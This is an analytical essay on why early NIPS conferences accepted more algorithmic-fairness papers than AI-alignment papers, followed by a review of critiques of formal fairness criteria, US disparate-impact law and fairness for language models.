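To tell whether reviewers accepted fairness research more readily than alignment research, we would need to compare the acceptance rates of papers submitted on each topic. The number of accepted papers isn't enough, because researchers may have submitted more papers on fairness.

### What the numbers can answer

NIPS accepted 12 fairness papers in 2016 and 2017, compared with five on alignment. Nobody has published the number of submissions on either subject. The closest figures come from a chart of submitted and accepted papers that NIPS showed at its 2017 conference. The chart has ten broad areas, such as deep learning, optimisation and theory, but none for fairness or safety. The organisers could presumably have counted the submissions that used that year's new fairness keyword, but their slides don't give the number.

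Without knowing how many papers researchers in each field submitted, we can't tell which field had better odds. At the average NIPS acceptance rates for those two years, the 12 accepted fairness papers would correspond to about 56 submissions and the five alignment papers to about 23. But if alignment researchers submitted 56 papers, NIPS accepted only 9% of them, and if they submitted ten, it accepted half, far more than average.

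Even a known difference in acceptance rates between fairness and alignment papers would be hard to interpret. In 2017, for example, NIPS accepted 29% of the papers that authors had posted online and 15% of the rest. Among the posted papers, it accepted 35% of those that reviewers had seen and 25% of those they hadn't. Reviewers may have favoured work they recognised, or better papers may have been more likely to be online and to attract readers. The programme chairs said only that many hypotheses fitted the data.

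The explanations below therefore mainly concern why fairness had more accepted papers than alignment. Each factor could have attracted submissions, appealed to reviewers, or both. A good explanation should also account for the timing, since fairness papers were rare in the main tracks before 2016.

### A constraint on a familiar problem

Fairness researchers could present their subject as supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) with an added constraint. Kusner and colleagues wrote in 2017 that most of the literature turned fairness into quantitative definitions and used them to solve a discrimination problem in a particular dataset. Anyone who had reviewed classification papers could review a fairness paper of this kind.

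Dean and colleagues draw a related distinction between fairness researchers, who translate standards that institutions already rely on into algorithms, and alignment researchers, who want systems that can learn any preference a person might have. A bank, for example, already decides whom to approve for loans and keeps records of who repaid, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to invent a scenario in which an engineer forgets to account for lava on a robot's map.

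But the alignment papers that NIPS accepted also had a familiar form. Most were about reinforcement learning, which had its own area on the 2017 chart. The form of fairness papers can't explain the timing either, because Kamiran and Calders were already relabelling training data for a classifier in 2009, and Zemel and colleagues put fairness into a loss function in 2013. A familiar form was probably close to a requirement in both fields, but fairness researchers could put more of their questions in that form, since it's hard to build a benchmark for shutting down an agent more capable than any that exists.

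### Did social importance normally count?

Several reviewers praised fairness papers for tackling an important problem, which might suggest that social importance helped get papers accepted. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to check whether social importance usually mattered. Birhane and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, sentence by sentence. They recorded how researchers justified their projects and which qualities they presented as strengths.

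| How the paper connects to a need in society | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Doesn't mention one | 68% |
| Mentions one but doesn't justify the connection | 17% |
| Gives some justification | 11% |
| Gives a rigorous justification | 4% |

Nearly all the papers (96%) stressed performance, and most stressed generalisation to new data (89%), building on past work (88%) and quantitative evidence (85%). None mentioned justice, and only two mentioned that the work could do harm. Researchers valued new methods and theorems more than other kinds of novelty. Very few papers presented a philosophical argument or a new application of an existing method as their contribution.

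As Birhane and colleagues point out, researchers write conference papers to win over reviewers, so the contents show what researchers believe reviewers want. If reviewers had often rewarded social importance, more researchers would presumably have claimed it for their work. A fairness paper therefore couldn't rely on its subject alone to get accepted. The same reviewing habits would have counted against an alignment paper that mainly set out an agenda, however important the problem.

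The study by Birhane and colleagues can't rule out that importance helped the few papers with a strong claim to it. Fairness papers made up about 1% of the main track, so a random sample of 100 papers would contain only about one. The researchers also chose papers by citations, which come after acceptance, and left out 2016 and 2017. Their findings fit the published reviews best if importance was never required but could make reviewers more forgiving of an otherwise borderline paper.

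### A problem that the law already recognised

Fairness researchers didn't have to persuade anyone that unequal outcomes could be wrong, because American law had dealt with them for decades. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The court held that such requirements, which lawyers say have a disparate impact, could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

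In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines for applying the doctrine to hiring tests. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A case that goes to trial now has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
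3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

For the first step, VerBruggen (2026), in *The Future of Disparate Impact*, describes a rule of thumb that a gap is large enough if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of another's:

lower selection rate / higher selection rate < 0.8

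Suppose an employer hires 50% of applicants from one group and 20% from another, the same rates at which the lender in the opening example approves loans. The ratio is 0.4, which is below four-fifths, so the employer would have to defend its practice. It would satisfy the rule by hiring 40% of the second group. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity, and a researcher can easily write it as a constraint.

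The third step resembles the problem Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm solves, since a designer can use the algorithm to look for a rule with a smaller gap and similar accuracy. But the law requires the alternative to be equally effective. In the worked example with the lender's applicants, the fairest rule raised the number of errors from 40 to 58, so a court would be unlikely to find that it qualifies.

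The White House gave the subject more recent backing. Barocas and Hardt had presented the first FAT/ML workshop as a response to its 2014 review of big data. In May 2016 the Obama administration published another report, on big data and civil rights. Kusner and colleagues quoted its call to study how technologies can "perpetuate, exacerbate, or mask discrimination" in the first paragraph of *Counterfactual Fairness*. Three of the four researchers worked in Britain, so the report's influence reached beyond the United States. Alignment researchers had no comparable statute or numerical threshold to cite.

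The law was 45 years old by 2016, so it can't explain the timing by itself. The White House reports and ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS fit the timing better. Dean and colleagues say that the investigation stimulated interest in fairness, together with legal arguments that automated systems could violate anti-discrimination law. But these events came too close together for us to separate their effects.

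The law also supported the view that discrimination was a problem more clearly than it supported the proposed solutions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the New Haven, Connecticut, fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. An employer that set a different threshold for each race, as Hardt and colleagues' method can require, would face a similar objection. Hardt and colleagues had also rejected demographic parity, the criterion closest to the four-fifths rule.

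### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

Fairness researchers have lost some of this backing since 2025. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability from civil rights enforcement. A month later, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases (National Law Review, *The Death of Disparate Impact?*, 2026). In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. On 4 June 2026, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that prioritises intentional discrimination (National Law Review, *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional*, 2026).

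Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the EEOC had requested in February. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The guidelines hold employers liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and the lawyers argue that this pushes employers to make decisions based on race. They would keep disparate impact only to detect practices that are significantly likely to be intentional discrimination.

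The opinion makes each step of a case harder to win:

| Step | What the opinion requires |
|---|---|
| Disparity | Proof that the specific practice, and no outside factor or other practice, caused it |
| Employer's defence | Only that the practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose |
| Alternative | Particular evidence of an available practice that has less impact and works just as well |

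Tests of aptitude or knowledge count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. The Office of Legal Counsel also argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if an employer takes it to change the racial balance. By that reasoning, an employer who trained a hiring model with a constraint on racial gaps could be breaking the law, even though the constraint is meant to prevent discrimination.

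The opinion doesn't bind courts, private plaintiffs or the states, and a later administration could withdraw it. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that it misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the June enforcement plan because employers increasingly use AI tools that can be biased.

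VerBruggen supports limiting the doctrine but wants a separate rule for algorithms. Someone challenging a hiring algorithm would have to show that it uses factors with no reasonable relationship to the job, or that it turns job-related factors into proxies for a protected attribute, for example by giving oddly low scores to degrees from historically black colleges. He doesn't want plaintiffs to invent their own tests of bias, partly because an algorithm may have to fail one test to pass another. Fairness researchers had proved this conflict mathematically, and he uses it to argue for narrowing the law that once supported their work.

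The theorems don't depend on any of this, and papers already in progress would have continued. If legal backing mattered to reviewers or authors, fairness research should eventually decline more in the United States than elsewhere. It's too early to tell, and checking properly would require the conferences to publish submissions by topic.

### Present harms and forecast harms

Dean and colleagues describe alignment research as an attempt to prevent dangers while people still debated whether or when those dangers would appear. A common explanation for its slower acceptance is that machine learning researchers considered such dangers science fiction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that some people did, but the experts surveyed put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one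 in three.

Surveys of researchers from the two conferences found less concern, but little hostility. They asked about machines that match human abilities.

| Survey | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% |
| 2019 | 2% |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI and 12% wanted less. The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which surveyed 296 researchers. Those contacted for the first time gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

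People interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond to the surveys, and someone can want society to fund research on AI risk without thinking that a particular paper belongs at NIPS. Still, given the survey results, most reviewers probably didn't dismiss the whole subject. The difficulty was more likely that they had no way to check whether a paper reduced a small risk decades away, whereas they could check the error rates in the COMPAS data in an afternoon.

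However, reviewers accept many papers with no foreseeable practical use, so a distant payoff can't have been decisive. Several fairness papers also described no actual harm. *Fairness in Learning*, for example, is about an abstract bandit problem. Present harms probably did more to bring people into fairness research and make reviewers sympathetic than to make any one paper acceptable.

Alignment research has since become much more prominent, but it isn't clear that researchers' opinions about extinction changed first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This doesn't establish a rise from the earlier median of 5%, because the median would still be 5% if 38% of researchers gave 10% or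 more and many of the others gave 5%. The main tracks also accepted a few more alignment papers while concern apparently fell between 2016 and 2019, so acceptance didn't simply follow concern.

### Workshops, reviewers and organisers

By 2017 the FAT/ML workshop had met for several years and given fairness researchers a common vocabulary. People who had attended it could review for the main track, and one of Hardt and colleagues' reviewers may have been among them. NIPS considered reviewers' preferences when assigning papers, so reviewers interested in fairness had a good chance of getting fairness papers.

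This wouldn't have taken a large community. At the average acceptance rate for NIPS 2017, nine accepted fairness papers would imply 43 submissions, which would have needed at least 129 reviews. Reviewers handled up to six papers each, so 22 people could have written them all, about 1% of the conference's 2,093 reviewers. In practice, the papers would have gone to both specialists and non-specialists.

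Some people interested in fairness also helped run NIPS 2017. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft @ NIPS 2017* (2017) lists Hanna Wallach as programme co-chair and Jenn Wortman Vaughan as tutorial chair. Kate Crawford, also from Microsoft, gave one of the seven invited talks, "The Trouble with Bias", and told an audience of several thousand people that the subject mattered.

These roles can explain at most part of fairness research's acceptance. Wallach was one of three co-chairs under a programme chair, Samy Bengio, and they shared responsibility for 3,240 submissions with 183 area chairs and 26 senior area chairs. The three fairness papers of 2016 came before her term. Crawford spoke in December, after the conference had chosen its papers, so her talk could only have influenced later years. Her invitation may have been as much a result of fairness research's success as a cause of it.

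Alignment researchers had similar opportunities on a smaller scale, with workshops at NIPS in 2016 and 2017 and a keynote by Pieter Abbeel that ended with their central question. But their workshops started about two years after the fairness workshops. If workshops take a few years to produce reviewers, that delay would help explain why fairness papers appeared first.

### Did alignment researchers write for other audiences?

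Alignment researchers may have sent fewer papers to NIPS and ICML. They could also present their work at workshops and in invited technical talks at research labs such as OpenAI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as Dean and colleagues describe. Researchers whose funders and colleagues already read their preprints had less reason to spend months revising a paper for reviewers who might not share their concerns. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for example, circulated as a preprint.

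If this explanation is true, reviewers are largely irrelevant. But the Berkeley group published at NIPS, ICML and IJCAI, so at least some alignment researchers wanted conference papers and chose among venues. Many others were young academics who needed publications to get jobs. Finding out how many papers were never submitted to the main tracks would require asking alignment researchers from those years where they submitted each paper, including the rejected ones.

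Authorship offers some indirect evidence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies who writes papers with whom in the two fields, and treats co-authorship as a more direct sign of engagement than citation, since people cite work for many reasons. It covers 4,564 authors, even after leaving out anyone with only one paper to keep the network from being too sparse. The early main-track papers are too few for that method, but their author lists are short enough to compare directly. Nobody who wrote one of the 22 fairness papers listed earlier also wrote one of the eight alignment papers. The fields were separate from the start, which makes it more likely that they had different habits about where to publish, though it doesn't show what those habits were.

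The two fields' main venues have since changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 main-track papers published from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and ethics. According to the paper, most peer-reviewed technical safety work appears at the machine learning and language conferences, while fairness research appears mainly at ethics conferences such as FAccT.

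The change fits better with changing circumstances than with a permanent advantage for fairness papers among machine learning reviewers. With such an advantage, the main tracks might have remained the primary home for fairness research. Fairness researchers gained their own conference in 2018, and companies began to use alignment methods in products that reviewers could try. The change could have happened without fairness research shrinking in the main tracks. About 53,000 of the papers in *Whose Safety?* come from machine learning conferences, and at the 2017 share of 1.3%, about 690 of them would be on fairness.

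## What did critics object to once formal fairness was accepted?

Much of the criticism came from people in or close to the field. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) expanded on a tutorial the two had given at ICML that year. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) had five authors, including two computer scientists who had designed fairness methods, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The five considered most fairness papers excellent on their own terms but objected to the approach the papers shared.

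### Five traps, and a risk tool for a court

Computer scientists learn to use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Selbst and colleagues argued that abstraction fails for fairness because fairness is a property of a court or an employer, not of the software it uses. They described five traps that abstraction can lead to.

Suppose a county wants a tool that scores arrested people on their risk of reoffending before trial. A judge sees the score and decides whether to release the person, set bail or order detention.

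Researchers fall into the framing trap when they model a tool's score but leave out the judge who acts on it. Suppose that, in each of two groups, the tool recommends jail for 30% of the people who would not reoffend. If the judge overrules half of those recommendations in the first group and a fifth in the second, 15% of such people go to jail in the first group and 24% in the second. The court's false positive rates then differ between the groups even though the tool's are equal.

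The portability trap means reusing a method in a setting it wasn't designed for. Assumptions that hold for hiring may fail in a courtroom, and two courts may have different problems. Selbst and colleagues called Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method, which works with any classifier, a "stand-out example" of portable design. ICML reviewers presumably saw that generality as a strength.

The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture what fairness means. It is illegal for an employer to fire a woman because of her race, but firing her for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same, so no statistic about outcomes alone can distinguish the two cases. People also disagree about fairness and change their minds through politics and lawsuits, while a definition in code stays the same until someone rewrites it.

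The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the people around it. The county's judges might defer to the score because it looks rigorous, or resent it and ignore it. At sentencing, a risk score draws attention to keeping dangerous people locked up, which is only one of several purposes of punishment, and rehabilitation may get less attention because no score measures it. A later government could also use the tool to jail more people, even though the county adopted it to jail fewer.

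Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technology. The county might do better to release everyone charged with a non-violent offence, which would remove much of the need for scores. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to ask whether technology is the right answer before they start modelling.

Formal work can deal with some of these problems. A researcher can add the judge to the model, and the papers on lending and policing feedback had already modelled some ripple effects. But a model that closely fits one court's judges is less useful to another court, so avoiding the framing trap means giving up portability. Refusing to build the tool isn't neutral, because it leaves the decision to judges with biases of their own. Selbst and colleagues accept this, and call for comparing the tool with existing human decisions as well as with other algorithms.

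Researchers have paid some attention to the portability objection. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, classified 1,570 computer science and law papers using their titles and abstracts. The share that focused on a particular domain, such as health or employment, rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023. Testing a method on COMPAS did not by itself count as focusing on a domain. Legal scholars were much more likely than computer scientists to write domain-specific papers, so the rise may partly reflect a growing share of papers by legal scholars.

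### One standard, unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel had a different complaint. They were happy to use mathematics but thought fairness researchers had chosen the wrong quantities to equalise.

Suppose a court knows everyone's true risk of violent reoffending and is willing to detain up to four people for each violent crime it prevents. It should then detain anyone whose risk is above 25%. The invented groups below have 1,000 people each.

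| True risk | Group 1 | Group 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 540 | Release |
| 20% | 200 | 300 | Release |
| 40% | 500 | 160 | Detain |

In group 1, 730 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 300 of them, a false positive rate of 41%. In group 2, 822 people would not reoffend, and the court detains 96 of them, or 12%. The scores are perfect estimates of risk, and the court applies the same threshold to everyone. The error rates differ only because more people in group 1 are above the threshold.

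To equalise the rates, the court has to use a different standard for each group. The less harmful option is to also detain everyone in group 2 with a risk of 20%, which raises that group's rate to 41%. The court then detains 300 more people to prevent 60 crimes, or five people per crime, although it had set a limit of four. Alternatively, it could release about 358 of the 500 high-risk people in group 1, and those released would commit about 143 violent crimes.

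Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people just above and below the decision threshold, but a false positive rate also averages over people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the COMPAS data. Starting from a single threshold of 25%, the best way to equalise false positive rates was to raise the threshold to 31% for black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. Their text swaps the two numbers, as the sentences that follow make clear. White defendants would then face too strict a standard. The standard for black defendants would be too lenient, which would harm black communities if most victims of violent crime live in the same community as the offender.

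They used the same data to dispute Hardt and colleagues' argument that equal error rates give designers a reason to collect better information. The scores were already about as informative for both races. Given two defendants of the same race, one who reoffended and one who didn't, the scores rated the reoffender as the higher risk 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% for white defendants. A designer could equalise the false positive rates by making the scores for black defendants less accurate, until they ranked only 57% of such pairs correctly.

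Critics also objected to hiding the protected attribute. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that ignores sex treats women as more dangerous than they are.

Corbett-Davies and Goel propose estimating risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everybody. If the estimates are inaccurate, though, one threshold doesn't hold everybody to the same standard of true risk. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that more accurate classifiers come closer to a single standard, within a margin of error. The proposal also depends on the outcome data, and arrests partly reflect policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel admit this, but point out that equal error rates don't solve the problem, because an analyst would calculate those rates from the same arrests.

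The remaining disagreement is about who is treated unfairly. In the example, a person who would never reoffend is more than three times as likely to go to jail in group 1 as in group 2. Supporters of equalized odds object that this burdens innocent people unfairly, while Corbett-Davies and Goel emphasize that people with the same estimated risk get the same treatment. Both descriptions fit the example, and more data wouldn't settle which matters more.

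### Test designers had been here before

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) showed that the disagreement was decades old, and that researchers who studied school and employment tests had already reached many of the same definitions. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates, or equality of opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity. In 1976 Petersen and Novick described what is now called equalized odds, though they didn't recommend it.

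Research on fair testing also had an impossibility result. In 1971 Richard Darlington compared four ideas of a fair test by writing each as a condition on correlations. Here A is the group, R is the test score, Y is later performance and ρ is a correlation. The last column uses assumed correlations of 0.2 between group and performance and 0.5 between score and performance.

| Idea of fairness | Required correlation of score and group | Example |
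|---|---|---|
| The score doesn't predict systematically too high or too low for any group (Cleary) | ρ<sub>AY</sub> / ρ<sub>RY</sub> | 0.4 |
| Each group's share of places matches its share of people who would succeed (Thorndike) | ρ<sub>AY</sub> | 0.2 |
| The group affects the score only through performance | ρ<sub>AY</sub> × ρ<sub>RY</sub> | 0.1 |
| The score is unrelated to the group | 0 | 0 |

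The first three conditions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to the group. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions for risk scores in 2016.

The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to fairness, and then research on definitions mostly stopped. By Hutchinson and Mitchell's account, the competing definitions gave no guidance on when to prefer one over another. Several researchers had concluded that the choice depended on values, which statistics couldn't supply. Novick and a colleague complained that the criteria obscured the real question of how to justify compensating disadvantaged people. In 2001, Cole wrote that decades of research had produced no clear test of fairness and no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

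Anyone who wants to set separate thresholds also faces a discouraging precedent. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking job applicants only against others of their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming, which Congress banned in 1991.

Test designers still use one narrower method, which is to compare how people of equal ability from different groups do on each question. If one group does worse, the designers look for the cause and may drop the question. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that machine learning researchers do something similar with a model's inputs, for example by comparing the incomes of people from different groups who have the same predicted chance of repaying a loan.

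Fairness research in machine learning has already lasted longer than the earlier work, which stopped after the decade from 1966 to 1976. It has also produced algorithms and software, which researchers can improve even when they disagree about definitions. But they could keep doing so without getting any closer to agreement.

### A fair decision in an unfair institution

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the trouble starts with studying one decision at a time. He quotes Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who argued in 2019 that fairness research had copied some of the worst features of anti-discrimination law by looking for bad actors, considering one kind of disadvantage at a time, and focusing on a limited set of goods.

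Green considers a risk tool that predicts perfectly. In the COMPAS data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If courts jailed everyone the tool predicted would be rearrested for such an offence, they would jail those same shares of each group. The tool would be calibrated and make no errors in either group, so of the main group criteria it would violate only demographic parity. Yet Green attributes the difference in risk to past and present discrimination, and pretrial detention makes a conviction more likely and later employment less likely. Courts would be punishing people for conditions imposed on them, and could cite the tool as evidence that they were being fair.

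He recommends reforms that reduce the inequalities behind the groups' different base rates, and reforms that make an unfavourable decision less harmful. In college admissions, for instance, this would mean better schools for black children and more ways to have a good life without a degree.

Chouldechova's sentencing example shows why the downstream reform could work. If the two possible sentences differ by a week instead of a year, the average extra punishment from the same unequal tool falls from two and a half months to a day and a half.

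Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness, which overstates what it achieves. The theorem still holds for every court where base rates differ, and will until the upstream reforms succeed, which could take generations. Judges have to decide cases in the meantime, and computer scientists can't reform the schools. Green's argument is more convincing as advice to governments, which can choose between buying a risk tool and detaining fewer people.

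### The case for formal work

Defenders of formal fairness reply that courts and banks were making these trade-offs long before anyone wrote them down. A judge who goes by instinct also has a false positive rate in each group, but nobody can see it. Once a tool's designers have to choose a criterion, other people can object to the choice.

Green answers that this clarity covers only a narrow set of options. If the model allows only release or detention, the analysis cannot lead to a third option. That is a fair criticism of many papers, but researchers can add options to a model. Liu and colleagues, for example, let the bank aim directly at raising a group's credit scores instead of equalising rates.

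Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, make a more modest defence. They accept much of the criticism and describe four ways in which computing research can still help people who want fundamental change. The dispute over COMPAS can illustrate each of them:

- **Diagnostic:** it can measure a problem, as ProPublica did when it counted errors by race.
- **Formaliser:** it can make people say what they mean, as when the two sides found that they were using different definitions of bias.
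- **Rebuttal:** it can show what technology can't do. The impossibility theorems told governments that no vendor could sell them a tool that was fair in every sense.
- **Synecdoche:** it can draw attention to an old problem through a new example, as the story about one piece of software did for unequal treatment in criminal justice.

The third role is a problem for anyone who wants to reject formal work altogether, because critics of fairness metrics, including Green, rely on the impossibility theorems, which are formal results about those metrics.

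Cooper (2020) takes a middle position in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, observing that fairness researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their moral ones unstated. One paper he discusses proposes making a classifier fairer by collecting more information about only the disadvantaged group. The mathematics is sound, but the proposal assumes that collecting data is harmless, when that group may already be under more surveillance than everyone else. The same concern applies to Chen and colleagues' advice to collect better data. Cooper suggests that researchers list their moral assumptions and check whether their conclusions still hold when those assumptions change, as they already do with mathematical ones. This would take little extra work and would fit in an ordinary conference paper.

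Similar objections apply to alignment research. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares the two fields and finds that both turn a social problem into a technical one. Alignment researchers often treat what people value as something for a system to infer from behaviour, and borrow assumptions from economics, such as that agents are perfectly rational. Andrus and colleagues thought that fairness researchers engaged more actively with such criticism, and were increasingly willing to discuss cases where the right answer was not to use the technology, such as facial recognition by police.

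### Did the conferences change what they accept?

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that computer scientists use peer review to reduce the harm their work might do. Selbst and colleagues cited the proposal when they asked authors to state the social limits of their methods. NeurIPS took a similar step in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact and had ethics specialists examine papers that reviewers flagged. The next year it replaced the separate statement with a checklist and kept the ethics review.

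These rules covered every subject, and concerns about surveillance and fake media probably mattered as much as the debate over fairness. The rules also required less than the critics wanted, since an author can add a paragraph on possible misuse without changing the method, whereas avoiding the framing trap requires studying the court. They did make authors consider a question that Birhane and colleagues found most had ignored.

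The position paper tracks that ICML opened in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025 are a bigger change to what counts as a contribution. Both conferences now have a place for a critique with no theorem or experiment, like that of Selbst and colleagues, and would have one for an agenda like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. By then, however, critics of formal fairness could already publish at FAT*, where lawyers and social scientists could review their work. Selbst and colleagues published there in 2019, as did Hutchinson and Mitchell. The main tracks could therefore stay much as they were.

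### Do the criteria work for language models?

If a lender uses a language model to approve loans, the 2016 definitions apply to it as they do to any other classifier.

Formal fairness criteria are much harder to apply to a general chatbot than to a system that makes yes-or-no decisions. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter gets a page of text, and no later event shows whether that text was right. The user may not mention their race or sex, though a name or dialect can hint at it. The same model may also draft medical notes and mark essays, and the errors that matter differ between these tasks. The title of *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) suggests there is little hope for a general solution.

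Test designers argued about a version of this problem in the 1970s. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, treated fairness as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Linn and Cole treated it as a property of how a school or employer used the test. A company that releases a language model is in Cleary's position, because it can't know in advance who will use the model or for what. It can run narrow checks, such as changing only the name in a request and comparing the answers. But a hospital or a lender would still need to measure error rates among its own patients or applicants, because the developer's checks can't measure those rates.
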